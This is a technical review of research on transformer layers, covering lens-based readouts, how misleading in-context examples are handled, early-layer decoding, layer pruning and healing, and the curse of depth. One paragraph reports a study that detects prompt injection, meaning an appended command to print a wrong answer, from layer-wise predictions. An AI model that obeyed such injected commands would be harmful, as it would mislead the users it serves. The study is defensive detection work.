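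Accuracy measured with the logit lens was similar in the earlier layers for prompts with correct and incorrect examples. The two began to diverge at a depth the paper calls the critical layer. After that, accuracy generally kept rising with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model from EleutherAI, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

The table gives average accuracy with incorrect examples, corrected for any general preference for one label. "Stopped early" means reading the prediction after layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 30 of 48 in the largest GPT-2 and layer 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. For the last two columns, the researchers removed only the attention or only the MLPs after that layer.

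| Model | Full model | Stopped early | Late attention removed | Late MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| Largest GPT-2 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

The effect is clearest in GPT-J, where removing late attention helped as much as stopping early, but removing late MLPs made almost no difference. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the GPT-NeoX average is weak evidence either way. The evidence from Llama 2 7B is stronger, because predictions read at layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets. With correct examples, stopping GPT-J early lowered its accuracy from 65.5% to 64.0%.

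Halawi and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Using only the toy task, they found five heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Switching off these five, about 1% of the model's heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect prompts on the 14 real datasets. Switching off five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the right one's.

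The harm generally grew with the number of wrong examples in the prompt. With 40 examples, GPT-J lost 28 percentage points when every label followed the consistent wrong pattern, 15 when the labels were random and 12 when half were correct.

On a dataset of film reviews, predictions read from early layers beat chance when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were "A" and "B". This suggests that early layers rely on what the label words usually mean, while later layers use the label mapping given in the prompt.

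Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the goal. If dozens of vegetables in a text are labelled "sport", the next one probably will be too, so copying the pattern may be the better next-token prediction. The late layers can therefore make the classification less accurate while improving next-token prediction, which is what the model was trained for.

These results may also limit how far the layer-skipping results from Llama 3.1 70B apply. Halawi and colleagues suspect that GPT-J computes whether an example is correct only after the critical layer, and that late attention then retrieves this information from the earlier examples. If so, the second half of the model influences later tokens, at least in misleading prompts. Skipping late layers only at the examples' positions would test this directly.

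### Replication with the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens doesn't work well. On a dataset of sentence pairs, when the examples were incorrect, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

The tuned lens can predict what later layers usually compute, so its early readings may show the answer the model would reach without the misleading examples. This probably does not explain the whole effect, because the logit lens gives similar results on other models.

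Belrose and colleagues also used the layer-by-layer predictions to detect prompt injection, in which text hidden in the input is meant to override the user's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions with an appended command to print a wrong answer. On five of nine tasks, the pattern of predictions across layers separated normal prompts from those with the added command perfectly or almost perfectly. Detection was much less reliable on the three sets of science questions, where the attack only partly succeeded. A simpler detector that used only the middle layer's vector did equally well on those five tasks.

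### Decoding from an earlier layer

If late layers sometimes spoil an answer, a model might do better by using an earlier layer's prediction. *Deeper is Not Always Better* (2026), by Xuanming Zhang and colleagues, including members of Alibaba's Qwen team, proposes a way to choose that layer for each token. It describes a Guess-Refine-Perturb pattern, in which early layers make rough guesses, middle layers improve them, and the last layers can push them towards generic words or words favoured by alignment training (the later training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences).

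The method, Confident Decoding, searches backwards from the last layer for a nearby one with lower entropy, which the paper calls an entropy valley. The selected layer is therefore usually near the end of the stack. For example, if the last four layers have entropies of 1.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 bits, the valley is at 0.6, so the method would use the prediction from the third-last layer. All the layers still run, so the method is meant to improve the answer rather than reduce computation.

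Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5, Gemma-4 and gpt-oss models and report improvements of up to 9.4 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 6.5 on GPQA-Diamond, the science questions that *RKSC* also used. The extra searching slowed generation by less than 2%. These gains are for aligned models on hard reasoning problems and don't imply that an earlier layer is better for ordinary text.

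The evidence that alignment training is the main source of disturbance in the late layers is less direct. The paper's proof that its search works well takes this as one of its assumptions, so the proof isn't evidence that it holds in real models. Late layers also harmed the answers of GPT-J and other models without alignment training when the examples were misleading, so alignment can't be the only cause. Comparing a base model with its aligned version on the same problems would test the explanation more directly.

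This entropy pattern also seems to conflict with *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, which found the lowest entropy at the final layer. Both results can be true if valleys occur only for some tokens, since averaging over many tokens would hide them. Confident Decoding would then choose the last layer most of the time, and its gains would come from a minority of tokens.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, which matters most for factual errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) reports that false statements tend to originate in deeper layers, and proposes skipping the layers most likely to produce them. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested a related technique that subtracts an earlier layer's scores from the final ones to emphasize what the late layers added. Its results give reason to doubt that such methods can recover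 rare facts.

The test used 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and the technique had to preserve at least 97% of the correct ones. In the best of the 24 configurations, it corrected only two to four more answers than it made wrong. In one setting, it preserved just 1% of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's correct answers.

The technique subtracts the earlier layer's scores instead of using them as the prediction, so it tests decoding from that layer only indirectly. But the paper's explanation is that the middle layers hold too little information about rare facts. If that is right, choosing a different layer won't help with those errors, because no earlier layer has the correct answer either.

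## How many layers can be removed, and what is lost?

How many layers can be removed from a language model depends heavily on which ability is tested. Some models can lose a quarter to a half of their layers and still answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. The same cuts make them worse at predicting ordinary text and can destroy their ability to write out the solution to a maths problem.

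Layer pruning deletes layers permanently, which leaves a smaller and faster model. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured speedup of about 1.3 times from removing a quarter of the layers.

### Choosing which layers to delete

There are more than ten million ways to delete eight layers from a 32-layer model, too many to test. Most methods therefore look for layers that barely change the vector passing through them.

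In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) search for a block of n consecutive layers. For a block starting at layer l, they measure the angular distance between the vector that enters the block and the vector that leaves it:

d = (1/π) × arccos(cosine of x(l) and x(l+n))

Here x(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l. The arccosine turns the cosine into an angle, and dividing by π puts the result on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). They measure the distance at the last token of each text, because only that position can draw on the whole text, and average it over 10,000 texts. Then they delete the block with the smallest distance and feed x(l) straight into the layer just above that block.

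If n layers are deleted starting at layer l, layer l+n receives x(l) instead of x(l+n), the input it was trained to receive. The mismatch is small if the two vectors are nearly the same. Because the mismatch passes through all the layers above, it can do more damage when the deletion is near the bottom than when it is near the top.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ShortGPT*, score layers one at a time instead. Their measure, block influence, is

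BI(l) = 1 − average cosine of x(l) and x(l+1)

They average over all positions and delete the lowest-scoring layers, which need not be adjacent. Neither method uses the vectors' lengths, since the next layer normalizes its input.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a seven-layer model has a stream with only two dimensions, so that each layer simply turns the vector by some angle, and two layers have to go:

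| Layer | Turns the vector by | Block influence | Angular distance across this layer and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 0.500 | 0.472 |
| 2 | 25° | 0.094 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 7° | 0.007 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 6° | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 12° | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 6 | −10° | 0.015 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 40° | 0.234 | – |

Layer 4 has the lowest block influence, 1 − cos 6°, or 0.005, and layer 3 has the next lowest, so pruning by block influence removes layers 3 and 4. Pruning by angular distance removes layers 5 and 6, because layer 6 reverses most of layer 5's turn. The net change across those two layers is 2°, which gives an angular distance of 2/180, or 0.011.

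Neither choice is clearly right, because both measures record how far the vector turns, not whether the turn matters. Layer 5 might write something that layer 6 uses and then erases. Small turns can also add up. Ye and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in Gemma 3 1B have very similar streams, but that layers further apart differ much more.

### Pruning and healing in seven open models

Gromov and colleagues applied their method to seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers: three from the Llama 2 family, two from Alibaba's Qwen family, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. After deleting a block, they could heal the model by training it briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. They used QLoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves memory by storing the original weights at low precision, keeping them fixed, and training only small added matrices. Each experiment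 ran on a single graphics processor.

The main test was MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. As more layers were removed, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to about 25%, the score for random guessing. The fall came with 45 to 55% of the layers removed in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Results were similar on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages. Healing helped only modestly on these tests, mainly by delaying the fall.

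In most of the models, the deeper layers were the most alike, so the method usually chose a late block. The exceptions were blocks that included the last layer, which had the largest or nearly the largest angular distances, and Gromov and colleagues conclude that pruning should never remove that layer. Men and colleagues also found that the last layer was important in Llama 2 7B, where deleting it raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while deleting only its attention made almost no difference (7.65). They suggest that the last MLP works as part of the output step.

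Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that needs no measurements and deletes layers from the second-to-last downwards. Accuracy dropped quickly without healing, but with healing the rule did about as well as choosing the block by angular distance. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the junction where the block used to be and doesn't teach the model anything new.

### Why accuracy can hold while the loss rises

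Before healing, next-token loss jumped at about the same point where the question-answering scores collapsed. After healing, it rose slowly and in a roughly straight line, starting with the first few layers removed, when MMLU accuracy had barely fallen, and it did not jump where that accuracy collapsed. In Llama 2 70B, this slow rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were removed.

Removing layers can harm next-token prediction much more than benchmark accuracy. When Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, without further training, its MMLU score went from 43.17% to 43.35%. Its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8, which means that on average the model gave the actual next token about a fifth of the probability it had before.

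A multiple-choice test can miss such damage because it compares only the listed options. Suppose the full model gives the correct answer, "B", a probability of 0.70 and the other three letters 0.10 each. After pruning, "B" has 0.10 and the others have 0.05 each, with the remaining 0.75 spread over tokens that aren't answer letters. The test still marks the model as correct, but the loss on "B" has risen from 0.5 to 3.3 bits, and a model writing freely would usually produce something other than an answer letter.

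Pruned models that fall to 25% accuracy can also fail in different ways. Su and colleagues pruned Qwen3-14B in several ways that all left it near chance on MMLU. One version had largely lost the answer format. It gave the four letters together only 6% of the probability and chose "A" for 80% of the questions. Others kept the format, giving the letters at least 80% of the probability and spreading their answers among them, but their accuracy was still near chance.

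### Written answers suffer first

Removing layers does more damage when the model has to write a solution. When Men and colleagues removed nine layers from the ordinary Llama 2 7B, MMLU accuracy fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, but accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. With a quarter of the layers removed from the 13B model, MMLU accuracy was almost unchanged at 54.7%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 28.9% to 2.4%.

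Length is one possible reason. If each token of a 100-token solution has a 99% chance of being acceptable, the whole solution succeeds 37% of the time, and at 95% per token this falls to 0.6%. Men and colleagues blame accumulated errors of this kind. When they let the prompt's tokens skip the chosen layers but ran every layer for the tokens the model generated, the 7B model's GSM8K accuracy recovered to 14.7%. This fits the Llama 3.1 70B results in the previous section, where late layers mattered for predicting the current token but hardly at all for predicting later ones.

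Pruning might instead remove a skill that mathematics needs and most exam questions don't. To separate this from the effect of output length, Gromov and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. This task requires long outputs but mostly tests knowledge. Accuracy stayed flat over a range of pruning levels, as it had without the written reasoning. On GSM8K and on HellaSwag, the test of plausible endings, accuracy fell as soon as any layers were removed. They conclude that deeper layers may matter more for reasoning, and shallow layers for storing knowledge.

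The MMLU half of this comparison is fairly weak. The unpruned model's accuracy fell from about 69% to about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, so the written steps may have contributed little to the answers that survived pruning.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They gave models problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors could not accumulate. After they removed a quarter of the layers from each of three models, average accuracy fell to 29%. Pruning therefore damages the arithmetic itself, though accumulated errors probably also make long solutions worse.

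### How much training can bring back

In the same paper, Shrestha and colleagues examined how much of the lost performance a small research group could recover. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models, then trained each pruned model on the original model's answers to a large set of prompts. This worked better than training on the answers supplied with the dataset.

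The table shows the average share of its original score that each model kept when the layers to remove were chosen by block influence and training used about 90,000 prompts. The written tasks are GSM8K, two sets of programming problems, and news summarization.

| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | Four written tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 47% |
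| Mistral 7B | 82% | 42% |

These percentages exaggerate the contrast a little. Random guessing scores 25% or 50% on multiple-choice questions, but close to zero on GSM8K. It would average about 32% on the seven tests. If we count only the score above that level, Llama kept roughly 84% instead of 90%, which is still well above 63%.

Training on the same kind of problems used in the test narrowed the gap but did not close it. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of three pruned models on solutions to GSM8K's training problems, then tested them on new GSM8K problems. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K after the general training brought smaller gains.

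Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, which has half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, had far more training. It learned to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. After further training on self-generated answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half of the original's accuracy, and it remained far below the original on the one-token arithmetic test. Nvidia reports better results after several more stages of training on maths, code and instructions, so the model can improve further. Still, these scores suggest that restoring such skills takes much more training than the brief healing that was enough for MMLU.

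Removing fewer layers reduces performance less. With only two layers removed, the Qwen and Llama models kept about 85 to 90% of their performance on the written tasks and ran 10 to 15% faster.

### How the outputs break down

One pruned model was asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It set up the problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, then got the next multiplication wrong too. Another pruned model wrote a sensible-looking program but closed a square bracket with a round one. Such errors persisted after retraining, as did references to undefined variables.

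Removing layers also commonly makes the output repetitive, but repetition explains only some of the lost accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues also deleted layers one at a time. In Qwen and Llama, the deletions that most hurt maths and programming left the text largely fluent. In Mistral, deleting layer 24 made the output much more repetitive without lowering its scores, because the model gave a valid answer before the repetition began.

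The type of failure also changes as more layers are removed. *ShortOPD* (2026) removed layers from Qwen3-4B until none of the 36 were left. Repetition increased until about 12 layers had been removed, then fell because the output had become too incoherent to form a loop. A low repetition rate can therefore be a sign of a badly damaged model.

Short answers can be misleading in the same way. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME maths contest. As they increased the share of layers removed from 30% to 60%, the average response shrank from 7,806 to 1,564 tokens, but the pruned model wasn't solving problems more efficiently. Many of its responses ended normally with a wrong answer, and at 60% it solved none of the problems in 512 attempts each.

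Song and Zheng gave pruned models repeated attempts at each problem to test whether they could no longer solve it or just solved it less often. The original model solved 29 of the 30 AIME problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. With 30% of its layers removed and no healing, it solved three. Across four maths and programming tests, removing half the layers cut this model's coverage (the share of problems it solved at least once) to 9.4% of the original level. For GLM-4.7-Flash, another recent model, coverage fell to 5.4% of the original level.

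Both are mixture-of-experts models, and removing half the experts from each left average coverage at about 100%. This isn't directly comparable to removing layers, because removing experts hardly changes the computation each token receives, while removing layers cuts it substantially. Still, the result shows that many of the models' parameters could be removed, though not as whole layers.

### Three meanings of "reasoning"

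All this seems to contradict Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), who call reasoning remarkably resilient in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* and say that models retain strong capabilities even at 50% pruning. They describe the score of a pruned model with the formula

S = S₀ × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

where S₀ is the original score, r is the share of the model removed, and P₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. A larger α means a faster decline. For reasoning tasks, P₀ is 0.95 and α is 0.22, so at r = 0.5 the model keeps 0.95 × 0.5^0.22, or 82%, of its score. For question answering, P₀ is 1.45 and α is 2.42, and the model keeps only 27%.

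The conflict mostly disappears once the tasks have names:

| Paper | Tasks it counts as reasoning | Reported effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues | GSM8K, HellaSwag | Immediate decline |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Written maths and programming | Severe damage, partial recovery |
| Sengupta and colleagues | PIQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, ARC (all multiple-choice) | Slow decline |

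Two papers reach opposite conclusions about performance on HellaSwag. Shrestha and colleagues use it too, but as a classification test. Their pruned Llama kept 83% of its original HellaSwag score after retraining, which could be described as either a decline or resilience.

The question-answering category in the pruning laws is a single test, CoQA, in which the model reads a passage and writes short answers to questions about it. Sengupta and colleagues interpret the collapse in CoQA performance as a loss of stored knowledge, the opposite of what Gromov and colleagues concluded. But the answers are in the passage, so CoQA is a poor test of stored knowledge. Like GSM8K, it requires the model to produce the answer itself.

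Guessing also makes the reasoning scores look more robust than they are. Two of the five tests offer only two options (counting ARC's easy and hard sets separately), and random answers would score about 35% on average across the five. LLaMA 7B originally scored 64%. Keeping 82% of that leaves 52%, so the model retains about 60% of its advantage over guessing. At 90% pruning, the formula gives 57% of the original score, which is an accuracy of 37%, barely better than chance. In a separate experiment that removed layers from gpt-oss-20B, the two tests with two options had the lowest values of α, as would be expected if the 50% floor slows the measured decline.

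Finally, the 82% figure comes from a fit that pools layer removal with two other kinds of pruning, which zero out individual weights or make layers narrower. For layer removal alone, the fitted curve predicts that a model keeps only about 49% of its original score at r = 0.5, averaged over all the tasks. This estimate is rough because the curve explains only a fifth of the variation in the data. The paper's advice that reasoning-heavy applications can tolerate 60 to 70% pruning therefore shouldn't guide anyone deleting layers from a model that solves maths problems.

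### From removable to redundant

Gromov and colleagues suggest that their results arise either because training fails to make good use of the deeper layers or because the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge. The evidence from written tasks already suggests that the removed layers are not useless. There are other reasons a layer can be removable without being redundant.

#### Different tests can spare different layers

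Su and colleagues removed 8 of the 32 layers from Llama 3.1 8B and compared several ways of choosing them. When they chose layers to keep perplexity on Wikipedia text low, they removed middle layers. Perplexity rose from 13.7 to 22.6, but MMLU accuracy fell from 68.4% to 27.0%, close to chance. When they used block influence, they removed late layers instead, which left MMLU accuracy at 67.1% but raised perplexity to 39.4. Choosing layers directly for MMLU accuracy also removed late ones and left it at 67.6%.

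A model can't have a single set of redundant layers if two reasonable tests disagree this much. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* similarly suggests, based on three model families, that no universal ranking of layers may exist. Early layers can also be removable. Gromov and colleagues found stretches of similar early layers in the Qwen models, and Shrestha and colleagues deleted some early layers of Qwen2.5 7B, one at a time, with little effect even on written tasks.

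#### Layers can cover for one another

Suppose two layers do the same job, and the model needs only one of them. Deleting either does no harm, so each looks redundant, but deleting both removes the job altogether. To measure such effects, Su and colleagues tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four models, treating pairs of neighbouring layers as units. For two units i and j, the interaction is

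(harm from removing both) − (harm from removing i) − (harm from removing j)

where harm means the increase in next-token loss. Apart from a few critical units, usually near the bottom, the interaction was positive for units close together and faded to almost nothing beyond about ten layers.

Without any repair, it was therefore better to spread large cuts over two or three separate places than to delete one block. Deleting the best single block of six units left perplexity roughly three to seven times as high as deleting the best possible choice of six. Healing the model after deleting a block, as Gromov and colleagues did, recovers some of this loss.

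#### A replacement can take over the work

Su and colleagues repeated their tests with a simple repair that needs no retraining. For each gap, they fitted a matrix that estimates what the missing layers would have produced, much like the maps Yom Din and colleagues used to skip layers. They then merged the matrix into the layer below the gap, so in most models it took up no extra space.

The repair changed which layers were best to delete. They now usually formed one block, or one block and a second, shorter stretch. When Su and colleagues deleted the layers that their search had chosen for repaired models but left out the repair, perplexity was on average four times as high. So the deleted layers were doing something important, but an operation that takes much less compute could approximate it, which makes "replaceable" a better description of them than "redundant".

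Healing is harder to interpret because it changes the whole model. It may only repair the junction, as Gromov and colleagues believe, or it may teach the remaining layers to do some of what the deleted layers did. Their two ways of choosing a block performed almost equally well, which fits both explanations. The large gains from training on GSM8K solutions show how much the remaining layers can learn or relearn. A good score after healing therefore shows that a shorter model can do the task, but it doesn't show that the original model did the task without using the deleted layers.

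#### Later layers can compensate immediately

In self-repair, later layers change what they do in a way that partly makes up for a missing layer, without any training. Suppose "Paris" has a lead of 3 points when it reaches layer 20, which adds 2 more. Layer 25 then halves any lead it receives, so the final lead is 2.5. Without layer 20, layer 25 receives a lead of 3 and reduces it to 1.5. Layer 20 contributed 2 points, but deleting it reduces the final lead by only 1, because layer 25 now subtracts less. The effect of deleting layer 20 therefore understates its contribution in the intact model.

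Self-repair could also explain why removing neighbouring layers together is so harmful, since the second deletion might remove the layer that was compensating for the first. Su and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of a deleted contribution later layers restored. The amount restored correlated only weakly with the interaction between units (a rank correlation of 0.17), whereas the distance between units predicted the interaction much better (0.72). They rule out self-repair as the explanation for the pattern, though it could still occur.

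Self-repair seems limited in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer hardly changed what the layers above it wrote, and layers that keep writing the same vectors can't be compensating much for the missing one. In the example, layer 25's output would change by 40%, which their measure would easily detect. Self-repair is more plausible in the lower half, where skipping a layer does change the outputs of later layers.

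### Pruning and the point where a prediction settles

A model can give the same answer without layers 22 to 30 of 32 even if its prediction was not final by layer 21, because layers 31 and 32 still run. The answer may become the top prediction only in those two layers, and the last layer is one of the most harmful to remove. Removing layers 22 to 30 is therefore a different experiment from stopping after layer 21.

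Some layers that come well before any prediction has formed can also be removed. Single-layer deletions in Pythia 6.9B showed this, and Qwen2.5 7B can also work without some of its early layers.

The rising loss is more informative than the MMLU answers about the output distribution as a whole. The loss rose as soon as any layers were removed, even after healing, including with cuts that did not degrade the MMLU answers. If the distribution had converged halfway up Llama 2 70B, removing some of the later layers needn't have raised the loss.

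The choice of layers to remove from Llama 3.1 8B points to the same conclusion. Removing late layers works best for MMLU, while removing middle layers and keeping the late ones works best for ordinary text. This is consistent with the middle layers working out many of the answers and the late layers mainly adjusting probabilities, as the experiments in the previous section suggested. The evidence is indirect because the scores are for whole tests, not individual tokens.

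A more direct test would apply a lens to the original model and sort tokens by whether the model's top prediction had settled before the deleted block. If early settling makes a layer removable, the top prediction should survive pruning much more often for settled tokens than for the others. The comparison should use unhealed models, since healing could change the predictions in both groups.

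## Why do late layers change so little?

Late layers change the residual stream so little partly because earlier layers have already increased its norm, so an addition of the same size changes its direction less. A deeper model may also do much the same work as a shallower one in more and smaller steps. There is evidence for both explanations, but some changes in training make late layers matter more, so weak late layers aren't inevitable.

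### A growing stream

Attention and MLP blocks read normalized copies of the stream, so their input has the same size at every depth. In a newly initialized model, each block therefore writes a vector of about the same length, as Csordás and colleagues point out, while the stream keeps growing.

Suppose the embedding has length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent directions are almost at right angles, so the squared lengths add up. Layer l receives the embedding plus the outputs of l − 1 layers, which together have length √l. Its relative contribution is therefore

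1/√l

Layer 4 receives a stream of length 2 and changes it by 1/2 of its length, which turns it by about 27 degrees. Layer 64 receives a stream of length 8 and changes it by 1/8 of its length, which turns it by about 7 degrees.

Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights. But to keep the relative contribution at 1/2 from layer 4 to layer 64, each layer would have to lengthen the residual stream by 12%, and the layers' outputs would grow about 800-fold. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so Csordás and colleagues expect it to discourage this growth.

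Weight decay may also help late layers, because it shrinks the outputs of all layers, which slows the stream's growth. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, varied its strength and found that stronger weight decay went with slower growth and more effective layers. Weight decay may therefore help late layers on balance, contrary to the first argument.

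The square-root rule also can't explain where the change happens in a trained model. It predicts a gentle decline, from 0.18 at layer 30 to 0.14 at layer 50. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the contributions hold steady through the first half and then drop sharply. The early layers of that model evidently write longer vectors as the stream grows, and something learned in training must account for the drop.

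The growing residual stream also doesn't reduce a late layer's direct effect on the prediction. The final normalization divides the whole stream by a single number, so vectors of equal length from layers 4 and 64 contribute equally to the token scores if the unembedding matrix is equally sensitive to their directions.

### The curse of depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) is named for the tendency of deeper layers to contribute much less than earlier ones. The paper attributes this tendency to Pre-LN, the practice of normalizing the input to each part of a layer.

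Their argument is about σ², the variance of the stream's coordinates, which grows with the square of the stream's length. A small change to a layer's input affects its output in two ways. The change passes straight through, because the layer adds its result to the stream, and it also alters the result that the layer adds. Normalization divides this second effect by σ, so as σ grows, the layer comes closer to passing its input along unchanged.

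To see what this does over many layers, Sun and colleagues bound the effect of a nudge at the bottom of the stack on the output at the top. The bound is the product, over all layers, of

1 + A/σ + B/σ²

where A and B are constants and σ is that layer's own value. Suppose σ starts at 1 and doubles at every layer. The values of 1/σ are then 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2 however many layers there are. All the layers after the tenth contribute less than 0.002 of that total. But if the variance grows only linearly, as in the square-root example, the values are 1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on, and their sum has no limit. Late layers can then keep making a difference.

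The proof places the growth of the variance somewhere between linear and exponential. Only exponential growth makes the late layers nearly useless, and the proof doesn't establish whether it occurs in real models. The paper's growth formula multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/σ at each layer. If that formula were exact, σ would rise by roughly 1/2 per layer and the variance would grow with the square of the depth, which is far slower than exponential growth. The proof also assumes that the vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed, but training doesn't preserve these properties.

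Experiments that move the normalization are more convincing. In the older Post-LN design, normalization comes after each addition and returns the stream to a standard size. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalization was placed. In the Post-LN model, the early layers were the most alike and removing them did little harm, while the last three were critical. In the Pre-LN model, removing most layers after the first made almost no difference. At the start of training, gradients were weak in the early layers of the Post-LN model and in the later layers of the Pre-LN model, so the placement of normalization seems to affect which layers learn most. Sun and colleagues found the same reversal in another pair of small models, and the Post-LN pattern in BERT-Large.

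### Scaling the normalized input

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input to layer l by 1/√l. This halves the input at layer 4 and divides it by eight at layer 64. The method adds no parameters. The table shows its effect on perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model size | Ordinary Pre-LN | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.73 | 25.76 |
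| 250 million | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a separate run of a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50 (perplexity from 14.7 to 12.2). In the smallest model, the variance after the last layer reached about 25 instead of 175. Removing a late layer from that model also did more harm than before, so its late layers had become more useful as well as more distinct.

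It is less clear that lower variance caused the improvement. Sun and colleagues also tried an existing method that only shrinks some weights at the start of training. The variance still grew much as it did in the ordinary model, but perplexity in the smallest model fell to 26.04, a drop about 70% as large as the one from LayerNorm Scaling.

The square-root example gives another reason for doubt. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, LayerNorm Scaling reduces the length of the stream entering layer 64 from 8 to about 2.4. But it also reduces the length of the vector that layer 64 adds from 1 to 1/8, so the layer's relative contribution falls from 0.125 to about 0.05. LayerNorm Scaling therefore makes late layers contribute relatively less in an untrained model, and any benefit to them has to develop during training.

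An independent test suggests that this doesn't always happen. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. LayerNorm Scaling slightly improved the smaller model's loss, from 2.18 to 2.16, but not the larger model's, which went from 1.96 to 1.97. In both models it moved computation towards earlier layers. Tuned-lens predictions resembled the final output at earlier layers, and interventions on late layers had smaller effects on the computation that followed.

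Kapl and colleagues suggest that the benefit fades as models get larger. The gain at 7 billion parameters counts against this, but the two groups trained their models for very different lengths of time. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 billion tokens, about 3 per parameter, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion, about 235 per parameter. The method may help mainly in short training runs, though nobody in these studies tested that directly.

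LayerNorm Scaling also seems to work poorly in very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, compared several designs with up to 512 layers. With a shared learning rate, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers. LayerNorm Scaling still broke down when the learning rate was tuned separately for each method and depth.

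Another option is to return to Post-LN and fix its training problems. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) changes the path that carries the stream past each layer so that the training signal from the top still reaches the bottom. The resulting models trained stably with more than 1,000 layers and outperformed Pre-LN models at every depth from 64 to 1,024. This supports the view that architecture limits how much a model gains from depth, but it doesn't show which layers became more useful.

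### The same work in smaller steps

Late layers might also change little because a deeper model divides the same computation among more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by comparing Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller one's. They measured the error as

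|actual vector − predicted vector| / |actual vector|

Layers of the two models matched best at the same relative depth, so the middle of one corresponded to the middle of the other. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched-out version of the smaller one. If the larger model had instead finished the smaller one's work and then done something new, the top of the smaller model should have matched a point partway up the larger one, perhaps around layer 28, and the layers above that point should have been hard to predict from the smaller model.

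The comparison covers only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. Some of the match is also unavoidable, because both models take the same kind of input and predict the same next token, so their first layers should be similar, and so should their last. The match between the middle layers is more informative, but even the best match there can be imperfect, and the part that the map fails to predict could include computation that only the larger model performs.

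Muhtar and colleagues isolated the effect of depth better by training models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. They tested each layer by replacing it with the linear map that best approximated it, and counted the layer as effective if this raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 million | 12 | 13.72 |
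| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
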